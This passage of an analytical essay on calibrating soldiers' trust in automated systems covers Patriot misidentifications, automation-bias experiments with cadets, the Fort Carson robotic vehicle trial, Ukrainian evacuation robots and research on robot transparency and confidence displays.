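Over-trust in the software was therefore only part of the cause. The crew believed a false classification, but their training had encouraged them to, and they lacked information that might have contradicted it. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for their own radar. Parasuraman and Riley's term "abuse", which means automating a task without due regard for the people who work with the automation, fits much of this better than "misuse".

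A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the way the Patriots operated. Their procedures were largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, but it was dangerous during the invasion, when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones, so fewer than one alarm in five would have been correct.

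In the F/A-18 shooting, the crew's main mistake may have been failing to anticipate what the system would do next, rather than deciding that its classification was correct. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a commander responded to a false missile track by ordering the launchers to be made ready, but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in an automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

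Crews can also make mistakes by rejecting correct information from a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement. A general instruction to trust automation less could therefore cause deaths as well as prevent them.

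### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. It leads people to act on wrong advice, as the Tornado's attackers did, or to fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Experiments on military decisions have focused on wrong advice.

Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether to describe its source as extensively tested or still under test.

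People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject. Participants who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified none.

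These figures do not measure over-trust, because they combine changes from a wrong answer after good advice with changes from a right answer after bad advice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so they had little to lose by accepting another guess.

The follow-up by Kahn and colleagues separated good advice from bad. They gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. In trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to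 AI.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people distrusted good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. The 45% figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The analysis includes 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 trials with AI advice expected from 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions.

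Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as "extensively tested" (8.5%) as when it was described as still under test (4.6%). Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good calibration. Trusting the tested source more was reasonable given the description, but the advice was equally likely to be right under either description. An army could create the same misplaced confidence by telling its soldiers that a system has passed extensive tests if those tests were poor.

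The experiment does not show why the cadets did better. Their training is one possible reason. They also took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. They were much better at the task during practice (77% correct, compared with 52%), although the adjusted figures allow for this difference. No one's life depended on the answers, and the cadets' reward was worth 0.1% of the points in a course.

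### Why better machines can get less scrutiny

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens when designers automate most of a job and leave a person to watch the machine. The person has to notice rare failures, but even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Operators who seldom do the work by hand also lose the skill they need when the machine fails. Bainbridge therefore argued that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training.

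Operators may also have sensible reasons to check less. Suppose checking a robot's route takes 30 seconds. If one route in 20 is wrong, an operator finds an error every ten minutes of checking, on average. If one in 500 is wrong, finding an error takes more than four hours, and a busy operator will probably start skipping checks.

More mistakes can then get through even though the machine makes fewer of them. In another invented example, a robot makes 50 errors in 1,000 tasks and an alert operator catches 45, so five get through. Its successor makes ten errors in the same number of tasks, but the operator has relaxed and catches two, so eight get through. The operator's trust may have risen by no more than the robot's reliability justified, but the small remaining risk still needed someone's attention.

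Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Consistency may matter as well as accuracy, since seeing a machine's accuracy vary reminds people to check it.

A long record of success also makes trust slow to respond when conditions change, as in the Beta model. If a robot moves to a new front where the enemy jams its signals, the operator may need to see many failures before they stop judging it mainly by its old record.

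### Attachment to robots

Emotional attachment to a robot is different from over-trust, though the two can look alike. Attachment is caring what happens to the robot, while trust is an expectation about what it will do. In a study published in 2013, Julie Carpenter of the University of Washington interviewed 23 US military bomb-disposal personnel. Some had named their robots, and some felt anger or sadness when an explosion destroyed one. They said these feelings did not affect their work, though people may not be good judges of that.

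An operator can be fond of a robot and still know how often it gets stuck, so naming a robot or mourning its loss is not evidence of over-trust. If a team expects its robot to complete seven tasks in ten, and it does, their trust is well calibrated no matter how attached they are to it.

Affection might distort people's judgement of a robot's ability. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), people searched an outdoor area with a robot, taking turns to examine cubes. They then solved puzzles, waiting for the robot's recommended answer before giving each of their own, and no one told them how well they or the robot had done. As the paper's subtitle, "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong", suggests, people could trust a robot's competence more than its answers justify if it seems attentive.

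In bomb disposal, attachment may do more harm by making people protect the robot than by making them trust it too much. Carpenter worried that operators might hesitate to send a robot into danger if they saw it as more than a tool. A team that sends a person to the bomb to spare its favourite robot may know exactly what the robot can do, but it wrongly puts the robot's survival ahead of the person's safety.

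## Why do some soldiers leave robots unused while others depend on them?

Soldiers may leave a robot unused because it is slow, breaks down or takes more effort than doing the job by hand, and not only because they are attached to it. In 2020, US Army crews testing armed robotic vehicles did many tasks manually instead of using the new technology. Ukrainian soldiers now send ground robots to fetch their wounded, even though mines and drones destroy many of the robots.

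The evidence is too weak to conclude that the Americans distrusted their robots and the Ukrainians trust theirs. Researchers asked the Americans about trust, but only twelve soldiers took part, in an exercise with no real enemy. The Ukrainian evidence consists of mission counts, units' own reports and interviews, and includes no measure of trust.

### The Fort Carson trial

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial at Fort Carson, Colorado, in which soldiers controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside modified armoured ones. Four of the twelve soldiers crewed two armoured vehicles, and the other eight formed four crews to drive the robotic vehicles and fire their guns. All twelve practised in simulation and then on the real vehicles.

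In the live firing, evaluators scored each crew on seven engagements, and a crew needed 70 out of 100 points to qualify in each. The crews qualified in 23 of the 28 engagements. Two crews qualified every time and a third failed once. The least experienced crew failed four times because it was slow to find and destroy targets.

The robotic vehicles' crews also rated how far they agreed with statements about the vehicles, from 1 (very low agreement) to 7 (very high).

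| The vehicle is | Operators' average | Gunners' average |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Capable of autonomy | 1.43 | 2.00 |

Every average is below the neutral score of 4. Judging by the decimals, operators seem to have filled in seven forms and gunners six, so some of the eight soldiers probably answered more than once. If there were seven operator forms, the only ratings that fit the operators' average and spread for trustworthiness are five 1s, one 2 and one 4. The operators also rated their trust in the cameras and other systems for seeing around the vehicle at 26 out of 100, compared with 51 for the gunners.

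The scores measured how quickly and accurately a crew dealt with its targets. A crew with little trust in the vehicle could drive by hand and still score 100, even if the autonomous driving never worked. The scores therefore cannot show that the operators trusted the vehicle too little.

The operators had reasons for their low ratings. For safety, the vehicles could travel only at limited speed in autonomous mode. Many features were still in development, and the vehicles had technical faults that the soldiers may not have been able to identify. An operator may take over from a slow machine just to go faster, and may be right to rate a faulty prototype as untrustworthy.

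Brewer and colleagues write that some soldiers had "less than optimal trust", which implies that more trust would have been better. But they do not report how often the autonomous driving failed or how it compared with driving by hand, so we cannot check whether the soldiers' trust ratings were too low. Given the faults and speed limits, the soldiers were probably judging an immature system fairly. Some may also have trusted it too little, since the soldiers were slow to adopt the technology even after substantial training.

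The gunners' ratings of autonomy are harder to explain, because they never used the autonomous driving. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have picked up the operators' opinion. Learning about a machine from a crewmate can be sensible, but it means that two low ratings from the same crew may be based on one person's experience.

The researchers also looked for signs of trust in what the crews said to each other. In transcripts of four firing runs, perception words such as "look" and "heard" usually made up 6 to 8% of the conversation, but only about 4% in the lowest-scoring run. They make up about 2.7% of ordinary language. Brewer and colleagues think such words might improve measures of trust. However, a good gunnery crew has to talk about what it can see whether or not it trusts the vehicle, and four runs are too few to tell whether the words reflect trust or good gunnery.

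### Using a robot that often fails

Bomb-disposal teams have long used robots they know to be unreliable. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine who drove a Talon robot daily in Afghanistan in 2013, describes one mission in an article for the Modern War Institute. He spent nearly 40 minutes driving the robot down a shallow ravine towards a suspected bomb. He stopped every few metres to compare the pictures from its four cameras, because none showed clearly what its tracks were about to touch. The rest of his team and the soldiers guarding them were exposed while they waited.

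The radio link also failed regularly, especially when buildings or ditches blocked the line of sight. This was the most common cause of mission failure for Rivero's team. When the link failed, the team leader had to walk up to the bomb and disarm it by hand, which the team "desperately tried to avoid". They kept using the robot because without it the leader would have had to do this every time.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

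Ukrainian soldiers face a similar choice on a much larger scale. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that ground robots had carried out more than 100,000 frontline missions by 20 August 2026. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a dedicated ground-robot battalion, about 95% of robot tasks are deliveries or evacuations and 2% are combat. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons of supplies in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. The brigade also reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of wounded and fallen soldiers.

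Few of these robots make important decisions by themselves. The head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1% of the technological systems used in combat are truly autonomous. According to Bidochko, most systems described as autonomous follow set routes or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. Someone who relies on a robot in Ukraine is therefore relying largely on its operator and the communications link.

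The contrast between Ukrainian units and the American crews at Fort Carson is smaller than it first appears. The American crews used their robotic vehicles, and most of them hit their targets, but they were reluctant to use the autonomous driving. Ukrainian units depend on robots but usually keep a person at the controls, so their heavy use is little evidence that soldiers trust the software to act alone.

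The robots are also vulnerable. Maksym Vasylchenko, whose company Tencore makes them, said in late 2025 that one brigade reported losing two to five a day. *The Robot Medics of Ukraine's Frontline* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), which draws on interviews from July and August of that year, cites a much lower loss rate from a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade. His unit had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to an operator's mistake and one to a drone. This record is consistent with a true loss rate of about 0.4% to 12% per mission, and a unit on a more exposed route could have a much higher rate.

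Units also avoid sending their robots out in daylight, when drone pilots can easily see the vehicles move. Loss rates from these missions are therefore a poor guide to how often the same robots would be lost during the day.

### What soldiers and commanders fear

The interviews explain why commanders accept these losses. Colonel Kostiantyn Humeniuk, chief surgeon of Ukraine's Medical Forces, told Small Wars Journal that drones had made it "practically impossible" to evacuate the wounded from the battlefield in any armoured vehicle. He said the army had lost the "golden hour", the period after a severe injury when treatment is most likely to save a life. Douglas Davis, an American radiologist who often volunteers in Ukraine, said many of the wounded lost limbs mainly because evacuation was delayed, so tourniquets stayed on too long.

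The main fear about robot evacuation is that the control link will fail or the vehicle will break down halfway, leaving the casualty in the open, within reach of drones and unable to walk away. In response, units have experimented with using several communications channels at once. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads a non-profit organisation that supports the military, said that evacuations also need distraction manoeuvres, artillery and aerial drones to protect the casualty.

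These precautions suggest that evacuation planners have a realistic view of the robots, relying on them without expecting them to get through unaided. The evidence includes little from the casualties themselves. Small Wars Journal quotes a surgeon, a medic and several people who work with robots, but it quotes nobody on what it was like to ride on one.

In March 2026, commanders near Pokrovsk ruled out using a conventional vehicle to fetch a casualty because the route was too heavily mined and exposed. Bidochko describes how a robot made the trip instead, travelling about 12 km each way in 12 hours. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the wounded soldier survived. In another case, a soldier had been trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Rescuers lost six robots before a seventh brought him back alive in a 64-kilometre mission.

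### The comparison with the alternative

It can be right to rely on a robot that often fails. In a hypothetical case, a wounded soldier is under constant drone surveillance and has a 90% chance of dying if left there. Four stretcher-bearers would bring the soldier back alive 80% of the time, but each would have a 15% chance of being killed. A robot would bring the soldier back alive only 60% of the time, but its operator would be out of danger.

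| Choice | Expected deaths of the casualty | Expected deaths of bearers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Send stretcher-bearers | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Send the robot | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |

A commander who wants the fewest deaths should send the robot as long as its chance of success is above 20%. The actual chance is 60%, but such commanders will all send it, whether they expect 30%, 60% or 95%. A count of robot evacuations would therefore not reveal that the commander who expects 30% trusts the robot too little and the one who expects 95% trusts it too much.

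On a quiet route, soldiers could be right to leave a robot behind even if it were more reliable than one that other soldiers were right to send out under the drones. If the four bearers would save the casualty 95% of the time and each had a 1% chance of being killed, sending them would result in 0.09 expected deaths, compared with 0.10 for a robot that succeeded 90% of the time.

The casualty and the commander may prefer different options. On the dangerous route, the wounded soldier has an 80% chance of survival with the bearers and 60% with the robot. The case for the robot depends on counting the bearers' lives too, so a casualty who would rather wait for the bearers may still understand how reliable the robot is.

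*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) cites Macdonald and Schneider's finding that soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to uncrewed ones when troops on the ground were under fire. This preference may have a similar explanation, since a failed air strike could be fatal for those troops, while using an uncrewed aircraft mainly protects the pilot.

The comparison also changes when a unit has several robots. If each has a 25% chance of getting through, there is about an 87% chance that at least one of seven will. A commander can therefore have considerable trust in a plan to keep sending robots while having little trust in any one of them. This calculation assumes that one robot's failure does not make the next more likely, which is doubtful once the enemy has found the route. It also assumes that the casualty survives the wait and that any failed robots break down before reaching the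 casualty. If a robot fails on the way back, the casualty may not get another chance, so a robot's record with cargo can't be applied directly to evacuations.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that whether armed drones reduce civilian deaths depends on what would have happened without them (Lushenko, Sparrow and Henschke, podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*). They look better if the alternative was saturation bombing than if it was not attacking at all.

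### Other reasons for heavy use

Soldiers' use of robots also depends on supply. Ukrainian industry delivered about 15,000 ground robots to frontline units in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024, according to the Modern War Institute. Use could have risen steeply even if soldiers' opinions of the robots had not changed.

Units also have an incentive to use robots. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian system called ePoints, which verifies completed missions and awards points that units can exchange for equipment. Tying points to completed missions gives some protection against pointless use, but a commander undecided between a robot and another way to move supplies may choose the robot partly for the points.

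It is hard to establish from the mission counts whether this reliance has saved lives. The Modern War Institute article says the Ukrainian General Staff reports that robots have reduced personnel casualties by up to 30%. Bidochko, however, describes the figure as a 2024 model's estimate of what systematic use of robots could achieve in the units they support. The figure is therefore a forecast, and "up to" makes it an upper limit. She also stresses that the estimate applies to Ukraine's war, in which an army short of soldiers holds a mostly static front and supplies it along repeated routes under constant surveillance.

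Robots are difficult to compare directly with stretcher teams where they have replaced them completely. If the 3rd Assault Brigade no longer sends stretcher teams, it has no current record of how they would perform. Its older records would come from a period with fewer drones, and units that still carry casualties by hand may have safer routes. The case for robots is still strong where commanders have ruled out vehicles and people would have to cross the same ground on foot. Bidochko mentions documented cases of soldiers who had to walk as far as 25 km to reach or leave their positions.

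### Cadets' willingness to serve with machines

Future officers will have to decide whether to rely on machines that are more autonomous than most of those in Ukraine. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College and Sparrow studied US cadets' attitudes in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), comparing two kinds of team. In a "centaur" team, people command the machines, as a centaur's human head directs its stronger animal body. A machine directs the people in a "minotaur" team, named after the creature with a bull's head and a human body.

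US cadets were more willing to deploy in centaur teams than in minotaur teams, according to a summary by Hepworth and colleagues. Their preference is understandable, since a soldier in a minotaur team would have to carry out the machine's decisions and bear much of the physical risk if those decisions were wrong. Lushenko says in the podcast that the research also shows cadets can be trained to trust and support minotaur warfare about as much as they now trust AI used for strategic decisions. Increasing their trust would be an improvement only if the machines were trustworthy.

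In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt (2020) reported a 2019 survey in which trainee officers were less willing to deploy with more independent robots. The survey covered more than 800 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy, nearly all aged 18 to 24. About 94% were at least somewhat willing to deploy with robots if a person controlled every function. This fell to about 87% if robots performed some preprogrammed functions independently, and to 52% if the robots could make preprogrammed decisions about using force in set areas.

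The fourth scenario described a robot that would meet common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon. Galliott and Wyatt say that a majority were unwilling to deploy with it, but the figures they give for the army, navy and air force average about 47%. Either share is much higher than the 3.3% who were unwilling to serve beside a robot under full human control.

The trainees' reasons are similar to those of Ukrainian commanders. Between 83% and 89% said reducing harm to Australian forces, allied forces and civilians was important to their views on deploying with such systems. Only 26.5% said the same about lower costs, and fewer than 12% about reducing harm to enemy combatants.

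Both surveys asked about hypothetical teams, and someone who says in a questionnaire that they would refuse to serve with an autonomous weapon might still let one carry them when wounded. A cadet might also trust the weapon to hit the right target every time but refuse to serve with it because they believe a person should decide whether to kill.

### Acceptance as more than an engineering problem

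In *The soldier's tolerance for autonomous systems*, Galliott (2018) argues that engineering is only one part of the challenge of trust between soldiers and machines, although military leaders tended to treat it as a largely technical problem. The Australian survey fits this view, because respondents' willingness changed sharply when the scenarios varied a robot's independence. But respondents may have assumed that a more independent robot would also make more mistakes, and better engineering could address that worry.

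Lushenko's experiment with senior US officers, the war-college survey of October 2023, separates the two explanations better. It randomly varied the technology's precision, autonomy, purpose and regulation, so highly precise systems were as likely as imprecise ones to be fully autonomous. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. But officers also trusted systems more if they kept some human control, served non-lethal purposes or came under international regulation. Lushenko defined trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but some of these answers may also express moral approval.

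Institutional pressure can also lead people to use technology they do not trust. In the podcast, Lushenko says military culture has taught senior officers to support capabilities they do not trust because their superiors believe the technology will decide future wars. If those officers order its use, high use would partly reflect obedience. Sparrow warns against the opposite mistake of deferring to younger people because they grew up with computers, since familiarity can make people less critical of a technology without helping them understand it.

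Some complaints about robots concern how well they work, so an army should not use Galliott's argument to treat every complaint as a cultural problem. The Fort Carson operators reported little trust in vehicles that had faults and could drive themselves only at limited speed. Persuading them to like the vehicles more would not have fixed either problem. An officer who objects to a machine choosing whom to kill, however, may still object if the vehicle is faster or more reliable.

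## Does it help when a robot explains itself?

Explanations from the robotic vehicles at Fort Carson might have helped the crews predict when the autonomous driving was likely to fail, so that they could use it the rest of the time. They would not have made the vehicles faster or repaired their faults. Transparency is information from a robot about what it is doing, why, what it predicts will happen and how confident it is. Transparency improves calibration if people accept more of the robot's right advice and less of its wrong advice. If they accept more of both, they may just have become more trusting. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which students, online volunteers and laboratory staff faced no physical danger.

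### Three levels of transparency

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out the model that guided much of the later military research. They wrote it at the US Army Research Laboratory and based it partly on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen next. The model sorts the information a robot can provide into three levels. In this invented example, a supply robot leaves its planned route:

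| Level | Information | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the robot is doing | "I have left the main track and am taking the eastern path to the forward position." |
| 2 | Why | "The main track has new craters that I may not be able to cross. The eastern path is longer but smoother." |
| 3 | What it expects and how sure it is | "I expect to arrive in 50 minutes instead of 30. My chance of arriving is about 80%. The radio link behind the ridge is the main risk." |

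Each level lets the operator catch a different mistake. An operator who knows the eastern path is mined needs only the first message. One who knows engineers filled the craters an hour ago needs the second, because it shows the robot's reason is out of date. A commander deciding whether to send the supplies by another route needs the third. Chen and colleagues did not think every situation calls for all three levels. When time is short, the robot's plan and its expected result may be enough.

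They also pointed out that someone who rightly rejects a machine's advice may then make a different mistake. Experiments with only two options cannot detect this, because rejecting the wrong option leaves only the right one. But an operator who rejects the eastern path still has to find a better one.

Chen and colleagues stressed that they did not expect trust to rise with transparency. A person who learns more about an unreliable machine should trust it less.

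### The Autonomous Squad Member

The Army Research Laboratory tested the model on the Autonomous Squad Member, a small ground robot designed to travel with infantry. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues predicted that greater transparency would raise trust, although Chen's earlier paper had warned against expecting this. They randomly assigned 45 students to three groups of 15 and had them watch a simulated robot travel along a set path.

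The first group saw coloured icons for the state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. The second also saw areas that could help or hinder it, such as rough ground or places where an enemy was jamming signals. The third also saw the robot's forecast of how much of each resource would be left at the end, and which information was uncertain.

Trust rose only in the second group, from 57.2 to 60.7 on a version of the Jian scale, and fell by one or two points in the other two. The pattern was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and no two groups differed reliably in direct comparisons. Scores on Schaefer's trust scale moved in the same directions, but the changes could have been due to chance. On the four questions about the robot's state that the researchers could compare across all groups, students averaged 76% to 78% whichever display they had.

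The students in the second and third groups could usually identify why one of the robot's resources had fallen (86% and 79% correct). The first group scored 31%, but its display did not contain the answer. Students could therefore read the added information, but the study did not test whether they could use it to make better decisions, because the robot never gave them advice to accept or reject.

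A related experiment, *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*, compared four displays. Participants trusted the robot most, and kept track of the situation best, when it showed its actions, reasons and predictions. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), trust also rose as the displays revealed more, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* lists lower trust as a possible drawback of showing uncertainty. Lower trust is a drawback only if the person trusted the robot the right amount beforehand. For example, a driver who learns that a mine detector is unsure about a wet road should trust it less there.

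### When reliability outweighed explanations

The Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) describes the project's third and final experiment, published as *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human–Robot Interaction*. Participants watched simulated teams of soldiers, each with the robot, cross a training course. The soldiers always responded correctly to events, but the robot sometimes misinterpreted an event and did the wrong thing.

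Participants who had seen the robot make a mistake trusted it less than those who had not, however much it revealed about its reasoning. They also rated it less reliable, and these ratings recovered only slowly when it made no more mistakes. Their confidence in their own ratings stayed low for the rest of the experiment. Sharing more of the robot's reasoning raised trust only in how it collected or filtered information.

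This is weaker evidence against explanations than the article's title suggests. In every condition, the robot reported its actions, its reasons and the results it expected. The researchers varied only whether it also explained the logic behind its decisions. The experiment therefore compared a detailed explanation with a more detailed one, and cannot show what would have happened without an explanation. People also have good reason to think less of a robot after seeing it fail, and a good account of its reasoning might confirm that the fault is serious. As in Boyce and colleagues' experiment, participants judged the robot but did not have to act on its advice.

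### Planning for several vehicles

Experiments on planning come closer to the decisions that matter because participants must choose whether to follow the machine. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had operators work with a planning agent for uncrewed vehicles. Each operator completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked information such as the commander's intentions, so an operator who always accepted its advice would have been right 62.5% of the time. Operators' performance and trust both rose with transparency.

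*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* (2024) describes an Australian experiment in which 131 undergraduates chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A software adviser recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time.

For half the missions, students saw mainly how much weight the adviser gave each factor. For the other half, they also saw graphs of its calculations. If the adviser had not accounted for rain on the route, for example, the graph had no rain symbol, so a careful student could catch the error.

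With the graphs, students accepted more of the right advice, by about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. They also became better overall at telling right advice from wrong, so they were not just agreeing with everything. But even though the graphs contained the evidence they needed, the students were no better at rejecting wrong advice, and following wrong advice could get people killed in war.

The paper cites two earlier experiments in which the benefit also came more from accepting right advice than from rejecting wrong advice. In a third, by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. One explanation is that people do not always study the information closely enough to check the advice, so a detailed graph might reassure someone who only glances at it.

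By contrast, transparency helped people reject wrong recommendations in Hussein and colleagues' experiment with a simulated drone swarm. Eloy and colleagues note that trust built on reliability could instead make people complacent. Accepting more of a swarm's advice is reasonable while the swarm stays reliable. It becomes dangerous when conditions change, because someone who has relied only on the swarm's record has no other way to tell which recommendations have become worse.

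### Automatic explanations from a scouting robot

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) provides some of the clearest evidence that explanations can improve decisions. The researchers recruited 160 volunteers online and analysed the results of 140, only one of whom was serving in the military. In each of three simulated missions, the volunteer and a robot searched eight buildings in a foreign town. The robot scanned each building and reported whether it was safe, and the volunteer then decided whether to put on protective gear.

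Both mistakes had consequences. Putting the gear on and taking it off took time. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team then had to restart the mission.

One version of the robot was always right. Another had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it called some dangerous buildings safe. Some volunteers received only the robot's verdict. Others also received either its confidence, such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or a summary of what its camera, microphone and chemical sensor had detected.

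The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much of the faulty robot's right and wrong advice volunteers accepted, because 16.7% of its assessments were wrong and volunteers could only follow each one or do the opposite. The estimate is rough because restarting a mission could change the mix of advice they received.

| What the faulty robot reported | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Mission success |
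|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 4.31 | 78% | 57% | 52% |
| Verdict and sensor readings | 6.07 | 91% | 34% | 94% |
| Verdict and confidence | 6.15 | 96% | 28% | 97% |

With both kinds of explanation, people followed more of the faulty robot's right advice and less of its wrong advice. The overall rate at which they followed the robot doesn't show this improvement because it combines right and wrong advice. It rose from 74% to between 82% and 85%, too little to distinguish from chance.

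Without explanations, volunteers trusted the perfect robot much more than the faulty one (trust scores of 6.39 and 4.31). When the robots said how confident they were, the scores were almost identical (6.18 and 6.15). Wang and colleagues point out that the faulty robot may have earned more trust because the explanations made it more useful, since people no longer had to treat all its advice with the same suspicion. An evaluator who had only the trust scores might instead conclude that the explanations had stopped people from telling a good robot from a bad one.

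The explanations gave no clear benefit when the robot was always right. Volunteers who were told how confident the robot was followed 88% of its advice, while those who were told only its verdict followed 93%. This difference may be due to chance, but doubting a robot that makes no mistakes can only lead to worse decisions.

Confidence was informative in this experiment because the faulty robot's other sensors still worked. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might pick up hostile voices, and the mismatch between the two lowered the robot's confidence. If all its sensors had missed the danger, the robot could have had high confidence in a wrong assessment.

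People who read the sensor summaries may work out that the camera is broken and have it repaired, which they couldn't do from a percentage alone. Yet volunteers who received percentages felt that they understood the robot's decisions about as well as those who received the summaries. People's feeling that they understand a robot is therefore poor evidence that they know what is wrong with it.

### When confidence displays help

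In the Australian planning experiment, about half the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these terms meant 90% and 60%. The labels did not improve their decisions overall. When the adviser was somewhat confident, students rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice.

The adviser's accuracy in the experiment helps explain this. If the adviser is highly confident in 50 missions and somewhat confident in another 50, someone who always accepts its advice will be right 75 times. Someone who rejects the advice whenever the adviser is only somewhat confident will be right 65 times, because even then the advice is right more often than not. The confidence label is useful only as a signal to check the calculation, and having the graphs did not make the students use the label more effectively.

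An experiment on aircraft icing by McGuirl and Sarter, described in the Australian paper, had a different result. Pilots who saw an aid's current confidence were less likely to follow its wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. The advice was right 89% of the time when the aid's confidence was high, but only 25% of the time when it was low. If each level came up equally often, a pilot who always followed the advice would be right 57% of the time, while one who followed it when confidence was high and did the opposite when it was low would be right 82% of the time.

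A confidence display therefore helps most when it separates right advice from wrong clearly enough to change what a person should do. These calculations treat both mistakes as equally bad, but they would not be equally bad on a mined road.

How a robot presents its confidence also matters. Chen and colleagues warn that people misread probabilities near 0% and 100%. Raising the chance of success from 95% to 99% cuts failures from five in 100 to one in 100, though the change looks small. They suggest using ranges or graphics instead of bare numbers, and training users to interpret them.

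They also recommend that military displays show the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people tend to take greater risks when thinking about losses. But an 80% chance of success is the same forecast as a 20% chance of failure, so if the wording changes a commander's choice, the display is influencing the commander as well as informing them. Showing both numbers might reduce this problem.

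### Workload and time

In experiments, explanations have generally added less delay and workload than might be expected, given that they take time to read and a soldier may have none to spare. In Boyce and colleagues' study, average workload was 38, 37 and 41 out of 100 for the three displays, with no reliable difference. Mercado and colleagues found that greater transparency increased neither workload nor response time. The Australian students made correct decisions faster with the graphs and found the work slightly easier, perhaps because they had less arithmetic to do.

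These results may not hold in the field. The Australian students had up to 25 seconds for each decision and nothing else to do. An operator who is also watching for drones and listening to the radio may find the same graph a burden. Eloy and colleagues found that their agent's explanations did not make the task more mentally demanding, but cite other research in which complex displays increased workload. A machine can also convey information without text. In one driving study that Eloy and colleagues describe, a simulated heartbeat showed how certain an autonomous car was, and drivers took over faster before a collision.

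Suppose a robot sends 60 messages an hour, each with an explanation that takes eight seconds to read. The operator would spend eight minutes of every hour reading explanations. If only six of the messages concern decisions the operator might get wrong, reading explanations for just those six would take 48 seconds. Longer explanations could wait until after the mission, when the crew has time to study what the robot did.

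### Cues only when they are needed

Adaptive calibration systems try to identify the few moments when a person needs information. Such a system estimates how likely the machine and the person each are to succeed at the next task. It then infers from the person's behaviour which of the two the person expects to do better. If that expectation seems wrong, the system gives a cue, such as a warning.

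For example, suppose a ground robot has a 50% chance of getting through smoke by itself and a 70% chance with a remote driver. If the driver leaves it in autonomous mode, the system infers over-trust and warns the driver. On a clear road, the robot has a 95% chance by itself and an 85% chance with the driver. If the driver steers by hand, the system infers under-trust and suggests handing back control. The system gives no cue after the driver makes the better choice.

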